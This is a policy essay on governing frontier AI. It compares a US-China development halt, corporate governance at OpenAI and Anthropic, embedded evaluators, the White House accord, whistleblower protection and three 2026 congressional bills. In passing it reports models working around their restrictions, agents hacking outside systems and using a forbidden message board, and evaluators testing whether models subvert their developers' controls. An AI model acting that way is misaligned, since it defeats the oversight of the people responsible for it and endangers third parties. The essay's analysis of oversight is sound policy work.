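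These ratings come from people who favor a halt, and the low risks in the first row seem to assume that it works. A halt that China or the United States secretly broke could be as dangerous as an open race, and could leave both countries knowing even less about who was ahead. The comparison is more useful for showing that every alternative has serious problems too. Light regulation, for instance, is easy to adopt but does nothing by itself to stop a race between the two countries.

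### Pausing first, then negotiating

As Lifland describes the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States would first pause AI development and then negotiate. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. American companies would resume slowly, and only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. The government would then also look for ways to slow China down.

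Pausing first makes sense in a stag hunt, because each country needs to believe that the other would stop, and giving up months of a lead is far more convincing than a speech. A pause might also persuade Chinese leaders that American officials really consider the race dangerous, which could change their own estimate of the risk.

But half a year of talks would use up most of a seven-month lead over China, and the first strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union took about two and a half years. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks an AI slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. China could also drag out the talks while it caught up. A deadline would limit the delay, but Chinese negotiators might wait for it to pass.

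How much the United States would be risking depends on how long safety research takes. If it takes many years, as Lifland thinks, a lead of a few months is too short to make AI safe, and the United States would lose little by using it up on talks. If a year or two would help a lot, as Amodei hopes, the lead matters more. Measures to slow China would help if the talks failed, but using them too early would support the Chinese suspicion that Washington only wants to hold China back.

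### Surveillance and the concentration of power

Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, argued about enforcement at the DealBook Summit on November 18. Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. According to Constantin, companies could still sell access to their existing models, make them more secure, and develop narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hendrycks said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now needed. Hodak replied that enforcing the pause would require a surveillance state.

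For the first few years, Hodak's objection looks exaggerated. The biggest training runs need thousands of expensive chips, and only a few companies and governments own that many. Inspectors would work in data centers, and most people would never meet one. Even under the much stricter agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, chips would have to be registered only in clusters above a size that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

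Hodak's objection is much stronger against a halt that lasts for decades, because as training methods improved, enforcement would eventually require monitoring home computers or policing research. Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause, so he can't answer Hodak by pointing only to its early stages. Scher and colleagues refuse to monitor home computers, which suggests that a halt on their terms would probably let some development through before it led to a surveillance state. A sufficiently frightened government might choose to monitor them anyway.

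A halt would also give some people a lot of power. American and Chinese officials would decide who may train which models, and a government could use a register of every large cluster against its critics or competitors. Companies could keep the powerful models they already had, but nobody could legally train better ones, so the halt might protect today's leaders from new competition for as long as it lasted.

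Continued development could concentrate power even more. If one company built superintelligence and kept control of it, a few executives could have abilities that no government could match. Under a national project, a president and a small group of officials would have those abilities instead. Even dictators need soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Someone whose obedient AI systems could do all of those jobs might not need anyone's cooperation.

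Barnett and Scher's ratings of the risk of bad lock-in only partly support the case for a halt. They rate the risk as high for a national project, but the same for a halt as for light regulation. MIRI is more optimistic in its later summary, calling the risk relatively low if countries build the off switch together. It expects a much greater risk if the halt comes after one country has already gained a decisive advantage, because that country could then dictate the terms, which is a further reason to build the shared controls early.

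How a halt compares with continued development depends on how close superintelligence is. If AI improves slowly, with many competing developers, a halt would concentrate power that would otherwise stay spread out, and Hodak's objection is strong. If superintelligence is only a few years away, power will probably become concentrated either way. An inspection system would then be easier to undo, because either government could expel the inspectors, while a regime protected by superintelligence might be impossible to remove.

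Continued development would also involve surveillance. A national project would have to watch its own researchers for spies, and governments would have good reason to monitor the users of any downloadable model that could help make a biological weapon. Inspectors who count chips and measure electricity would learn much less about people's private lives. A halt that relied mostly on those inspections would restrict freedom less than one that also policed research, but it would weaken faster as training methods improved.

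## Reforming AI companies

An AI company can change how it makes decisions on its own, whereas a halt requires rival governments to agree. Its staff also know more about its models than any regulator or foreign inspector. Reformers want to make better use of that knowledge by changing who appoints the directors, what duties the directors owe, who can veto a launch, what outsiders can see, and whether staff can safely raise concerns.

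Suppose again that a company's testers find that a new model works around its restrictions. The table follows their warning under each reform:

| What changes | How the warning leads to a decision | Where it can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | Executives inform the board, which can replace a chief executive who ignores the danger | Executives don't inform the board, or staff and investors reject its decision |
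| What duties directors owe | Directors may, or must, put safety ahead of profit when they vote | Few people have the right to sue, and courts seldom second-guess directors |
| Who can veto a launch | Testers report to a safety committee, which stops the release | The committee depends on the company for information, or the danger arises before any release |
| What outsiders see | Evaluators find the problem themselves and publish it | The company limits their access or removes the evidence |
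| Whether staff can speak | Testers go to a regulator or the public | They fear losing their jobs or shares, or the regulator can't act |

A warning usually has to pass through several people to reach the board. If there are four and each passes it on 80 percent of the time, it gets there in $0.8^4$, or 41 percent, of cases. Making one of the four perfectly reliable raises this to 51 percent, while adding a separate route that works half the time raises it to 70 percent. These numbers are invented, and both routes may fail together if the same company culture blocks them. Still, the example suggests that outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers could help more than further improving the usual route.

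But getting the warning to the right person may not be enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the warnings reached people who could have acted on them. This is more direct evidence of bad judgment than the August investigations provided, although it doesn't establish that the executives were protecting profits.

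### Nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in its 2018 charter it declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and OpenAI warned investors that they might never see a return. On paper, few companies have given their directors more freedom to put safety first.

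On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were also expecting to sell shares soon, at a company valuation of around $86 billion. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

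The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen in a dispute over a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so the loss of trust wasn't entirely separate from safety. Employees might have reacted differently if the board had shown them an alarming test result.

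In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different version in October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and kept considerable powers:

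- It appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' profits.

OpenAI gave these commitments to the two attorneys general, which makes them harder to drop than a promise in a blog post. But almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

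The commitments may also come under pressure when OpenAI sells shares to the public. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure got in the way of a good valuation, OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Basu reports that Altman has said OpenAI will delay its public offering until it can "make confident safety decisions".

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

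Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but its founders didn't think that was enough. As Anthropic explained in 2023, the law permits directors to balance the public's interests against profit, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, stockholders who want to sue over how directors strike that balance need 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed on a stock exchange. A listing therefore makes such a case much easier to bring, though not to win, since directors mainly have to show that their decision was informed and disinterested.

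The founders' solution was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the directors, and eventually a majority. Directors they elected became a majority of the board in April 2026. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

The Trust cannot veto a launch. Worried trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the directors would then have to overrule the executives. This could take a long time. The Trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the choice until May 2024.

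Trustees may also not learn about a problem. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. Trustees also have to know what to request, which is difficult if the testers' warning never left the research team.

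Anthropic's stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 blog post, reproduces the rules in force at the time. Under those rules, a change from November 2025 onward would need either 85 percent of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own stock, or large majorities of the founders' and later investors' shares and half of the earliest investors' shares. It would also need three-quarters of the board, which on a five-member board means four directors, including at least two of the three elected by the Trust.

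Those are fairly strong protections, but a newer arrangement favors the founders. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that a special Class F share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust would take charge only after enough founders had left. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

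The Trust could protect Anthropic from impatient stockholders. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes a company expected to ask investors for patience in its first years on the stock market as it burns through billions of dollars. But the Trust is supposed to be most useful when Anthropic's leaders are wrong, and it can't do much if the staff side with them, as OpenAI's staff did with Altman.

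| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to protect the mission | The OpenAI Foundation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Power over the board | Appoints and removes the directors | Elects a majority |
| Power over a release | A Foundation committee can halt it | None, except through the directors |
| What directors may consider on safety | Only the mission | The mission, stockholders and others affected |
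| Who could weaken the arrangement | OpenAI, apparently with the attorneys general's agreement | The founders and employees together |

OpenAI's design looks stronger on paper, mainly because it includes a direct veto and gives public officials a role. But how well a veto works depends on the people who hold it, so a board with weaker powers and more independent directors could still do better.

### Promises to pause

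Companies have also promised in advance to stop under certain conditions. In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful, like-minded project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough to qualify.

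Anthropic made a more practical promise in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its existing safeguards. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a much weaker version that calls for stopping only if the company is leading the race and sees a material risk of catastrophe. It argued that the strictest safeguards needed coordination across the industry, and that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

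Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave another reason. The strict promise had put pressure on staff to play down what the models could do, since finding a dangerous ability might oblige the company to stop. This is a serious problem for any rule under which a company tests its own models and faces restrictions if the results are bad. A company could solve it by weakening the promise, as Anthropic did, or by having someone else test the models.

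A disagreement later in the year shows the value of a second opinion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's judgment that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Under a strict rule, whether development continues could depend on who decides if a model has crossed a threshold.

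Anthropic could weaken its promise without any outsider's consent. The Trust's directors weren't yet a majority in February, though they might well have agreed with the change. Competition now limits what the company will promise. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants any slowdown to apply across the industry, and it warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pretraining, which suggests that it will still give up some time voluntarily.

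### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't judge by sending questions to a model.

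Anthropic began giving METR deeper access in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

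METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, shows how much difference redactions can make. It covers how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the one it described in October.

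Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, and they know that only because METR kept the right to disclose how much the redactions affected its findings. The report still had some effect. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes concern in the field about how close companies are to recursive self-improvement, and new calls to regulate it.

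Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" as well. The program in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company announced on November 16, is more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give the main terms:

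| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice (six staff, four months) | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
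| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating (six weeks) | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The models' internal workings | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Both Apollo and Transluce may explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for more access OpenAI turned down. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

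Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told MPR News that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage the worried employees evaluators most need to hear from. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

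The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap, since under it the public would have learned little from Transluce about the main model in the July attack. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with it directly. This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because it lets evaluators bypass the executives and reach the one body at OpenAI that can halt a release.

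Anthropic likens METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who also work inside the institutions they oversee. But American bank examiners work for government agencies that can demand a bank's records and issue binding orders, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent, and nobody has to act on its findings. METR has the advantage of being able to publish, while bank examiners must keep most of what they find confidential.

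Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence standard for auditors. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field where the experts mostly know each other, but they are a good reason to use several evaluators and rotate them.

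### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments. The companies added dates in December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

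| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on models' abilities and alignment, during training and use | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form it by December 31 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31 |
| An independent board committee that receives the teams' and auditors' reports | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31 |

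The fourth commitment is the most ambitious, because it could let an auditor's warning bypass the executives and reach directors who can act on it. The accord also covers training, so in principle it applies to models that a company never releases. But it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no penalty under the accord.

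Each company chooses its own auditor and has no deadline for finishing the audit. Companies must also hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards to audit, an order Cotra (2026) had already warned against in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. An early audit could still check simpler things, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, a check that would have been useful in 2026.

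The signatories left open the possibility of making the commitments law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

### Protection for whistleblowers

If executives ignore a warning and evaluators miss the problem, staff may be the only people left who can raise it. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. For some, those shares were most of what they owned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for an end to such agreements and for an anonymous way to take concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts.

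California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly inform directors about the reports.

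The law may not protect an engineer outside the safety team or an employee who goes to a newspaper. It also mainly protects reports about catastrophic danger, so someone who noticed agents using a forbidden message board would have had to guess whether that was serious enough. A broader law could protect any worker or contractor who honestly reports a safety problem to a regulator. This would lead to some mistaken reports and a greater risk of leaks, but these drawbacks seem modest if officials keep the reports confidential. Regulators would still need the power to act on good reports.

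### Whether companies should set their own pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks reforms like these leave the wrong people in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and that Amodei's worries didn't stop him from taking the company public. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. The weakened promise to pause is a fairly good example of this.

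Karpf sees a dilemma in paying embedded evaluators. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, with money from people invested in the company, they aren't independent. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work, they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. The comparison isn't exact, since evaluators such as Transluce take no fee and can publish their disagreements. But his point about careers is convincing, and banning evaluators from joining the company for a year or two afterward would only partly solve the problem. Karpf thinks bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

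Amodei's November essay offers the companies' best reply, though it doesn't mention Karpf by name. Amodei believes a leading company can start a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

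Embedded evaluators are a reasonable test of this theory. Anthropic committed to them in September, Altman promptly promised the same, and within about two months OpenAI had signed agreements with four organizations. A treaty or statute would have taken longer. But OpenAI's version gave evaluators less than Altman had promised, and nobody could make him keep the promise. Competition spread the practice but probably also weakened it, since every company has secrets it doesn't want its rivals to learn.

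The two men disagree less than Karpf's title suggests, because Amodei also wants a law that makes embedded evaluators compulsory. Karpf's remaining objection is that the industry shouldn't design the rules it must follow. Anthropic is targeting December 15 for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. The proposal will answer much of Karpf's criticism if it would let evaluators stay and see what they need even after a company has asked them to leave.

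## Reforming government regulators and international bodies

Evaluators can stay at a company against its wishes only if a law allows it and the government enforces that law. The American and British governments already test frontier models, but mostly when companies invite them to.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed it in 2025 from the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Congress has not written CAISI into law yet, so a later secretary could presumably close it. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of a government ministry. Neither was set up with the power to demand a model from a company or to stop one.

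Congress gave CAISI's predecessor about $10 million for 2024. In 2025, the British institute had about £66 million a year (roughly $85 million) and more than 100 technical staff. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research. The institutes don't need to match that, because testing a model costs far less than developing one. But the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI credits in six days. At that rate, an agency would spend about $24 million a year on computing alone, more than twice the American institute's entire 2024 budget.

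More money, though, would fix only one of three weaknesses, because agencies also need legal power and independence. A better-funded British institute still couldn't enter a company without its permission. The European Commission's AI Office has the legal power that the two institutes lack, but nearly five months after the July attack it was still assessing the companies' replies. An agency with plenty of power and staff could still do whatever the industry or the president wanted.

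American legislators have paid more attention to regulators' powers than to their capacity. In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office, the draft would have put CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. In July, they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, found that the bill included no appropriation or special hiring authority and gave the office little power to charge fees. The bill would nonetheless have given the office 180 days to write its main rules.

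### Three bills from late 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI: a revised FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Trahan; Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican among the five. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

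| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, with CAISI setting many of the requirements |
| Approval | No general requirement | Required before release | Models must meet federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
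| What the government can block | Dangerous models | Dangerous models, and any release it hasn't approved | Releases that look unacceptably dangerous, plus emergency orders to halt |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version relied on published safety frameworks, outside verification and emergency orders. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes orders backed by fines of up to $10 million a day, far more than California's $1 million per violation. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model's development, storage or use would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Officials could therefore act before such harm occurs, whereas Lieu's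 kill switch bill lets the government act only after an incident.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, mainly because it directly addresses recursive self-improvement. Under the act, CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on inputs such as computing power, and to keep people meaningfully in charge of the work. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

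The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. After the July attack, this would presumably have given Hugging Face a claim against OpenAI. Liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers, so officials don't have to foresee each one. It works poorly for the largest catastrophes, since no company can pay for more damage than it is worth. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing an earlier blueprint for federal rules, calls liability the hardest part to pin down.

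The federal proposals' treatment of state law changed the most during the year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would also have overridden state laws, in return for a duty of care and a federal power to block models. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged it worse than nothing as written because it overrode so much state law. All three December proposals let states go further than the federal rules. Jacobs called hers a floor and not a ceiling in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

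### One model under the MONITOR Act

Suppose the MONITOR Act is in force, and the company from the earlier examples trains a model that sometimes works around its restrictions. As Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, events would go roughly like this:

1. The company trains the model. It needs approval only to release a model, so it doesn't have to ask anyone at this stage.
2. A private verification organization tests the model and finds the problem.
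3. The regulator in the Commerce Department considers the results and decides whether the company may release the model.
4. If the regulator refuses, the company can fix the problem and apply again, or keep the model for its own use.

The chief executive who ignored the safety staff can no longer overrule them alone, because a release now needs the regulator's agreement. Schiff (2026) had argued for something similar in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calling independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and saying the law should require them.

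The fourth step is the weakest because a company that keeps its model in-house can still use it for AI research. A release license also wouldn't have covered the main model in the July attack. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test a model before the company uses it internally, as well as before release.

Hashim and colleagues think licensing under the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes further in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, describing the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The White House has denied that companies need its permission. If ARI is even partly right, though, the practical choice is between informal licensing and licensing with published rules.

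### Expertise and delay

A new regulator would have to compete for staff with the companies it regulates. Ordinary federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 a year, and a frontier company may pay an experienced researcher several times as much. Special pay rules would help, and some people would accept less money for work they consider important, as some staff at the British institute do.

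The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills avoid much of this problem by leaving the testing to private organizations. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends this choice, arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet and that private verifiers could compete to invent them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, similarly argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work.

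The Institute for Security and Technology is less convinced. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. Having so few developers also makes it harder for verifiers to stay independent, because one that serves all five would lose about a fifth of its business by offending one of them. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning verifiers to companies and paying the verifiers from a common fund, whether the testers work for the government or a private firm.

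Staff shortages can also do more damage than they first appear to. As an illustration, suppose five companies each submit six models a year, and a review takes one team eight weeks on average. That makes 240 weeks of work, enough to occupy $240/52 = 4.6$ teams, so five teams seem sufficient. But applications arrive irregularly, and some reviews drag on. If both vary at random, the standard formula for queues gives these results:

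| Teams | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17 weeks |
| 6 | Under 3 weeks |
| 7 | Under 1 week |

Losing one team out of six would therefore add more than three months to the average wait. Congress would have to decide what happens to a model whose review is late. If the agency were understaffed, automatic approval would let dangerous models through, but making developers wait would unintentionally slow the industry down. American drug law uses both defaults. A company may start human trials 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it.

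Congress has to pass a law before any of this can happen. Between the start of summer and mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills cleared House committees, but none reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may help, but President Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September and could veto whatever they pass.

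A law would then need time to take effect. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the standards and the limits on growth would take effect in September 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement might come in 2027. He may well be wrong, but a regulator that starts work after the main danger would be of little use. Early emergency powers are a sensible precaution, although the officials using them would have no standards to apply and few experts to ask.

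### Political control

All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will, and the secretary is also supposed to promote American industry. In June 2026, Secretary Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models with little explanation, which shows what can go wrong. Another secretary might be lenient with friendly companies or demand favors in exchange for approval.

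Sanders and Casar's proposed agency wouldn't solve this. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose head would also answer to the president.

Congress traditionally protected regulators from such pressure by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court has made this much harder. In *Seila Law* (2020), it ruled that Congress couldn't protect the sole director of a powerful agency in this way. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), it let Trump keep members of two labor boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. The justices suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case, and an AI regulator would have trouble claiming the same status.

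Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. If a statute lets officials block models that pose "unacceptable" risks, a judge may make the final decision about what Congress meant. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, but vague wording is now riskier.

Legislators can also protect a regulator by requiring it to publish its criteria and reasons, giving companies a quick appeal, and letting evaluators release their findings even if the secretary disagrees. ARI wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model. State laws help too, because a governor or state attorney general answers to different voters. Lau and colleagues mention that Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Companies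 would have a hard time if many states made conflicting demands, but state laws prevent a single weak or hostile official in Washington from deciding everything.

### Capture and Anthropic's draft bill

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. It usually happens because staff hope for industry jobs or officials depend on companies for information. An industry can also shape a regulator before it exists by helping to write the law that creates it.

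On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act of July:

- Outside evaluators would assess the companies but could certify themselves. Bullock expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".
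- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft didn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.
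- The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.
- The bill would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The last item is awkward for Anthropic, which had supported all three laws. The draft also had some strengths. Hashim prefers its company security provisions to those in the FRONTIER Act, and the draft addressed both automated AI research and models that escape containment.

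After its experience in June, Anthropic had reason to want judges involved. If the draft had been law, Lutnick would have had to explain the danger to a court first, and might well have lost. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said after the leak that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

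In November, Amodei called for a law that would let the government block models through an administrative process and let states go further in most areas. That is a big change in six weeks. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or the draft may never have been its full position. Either way, the critics could object in time only because somebody leaked the draft.

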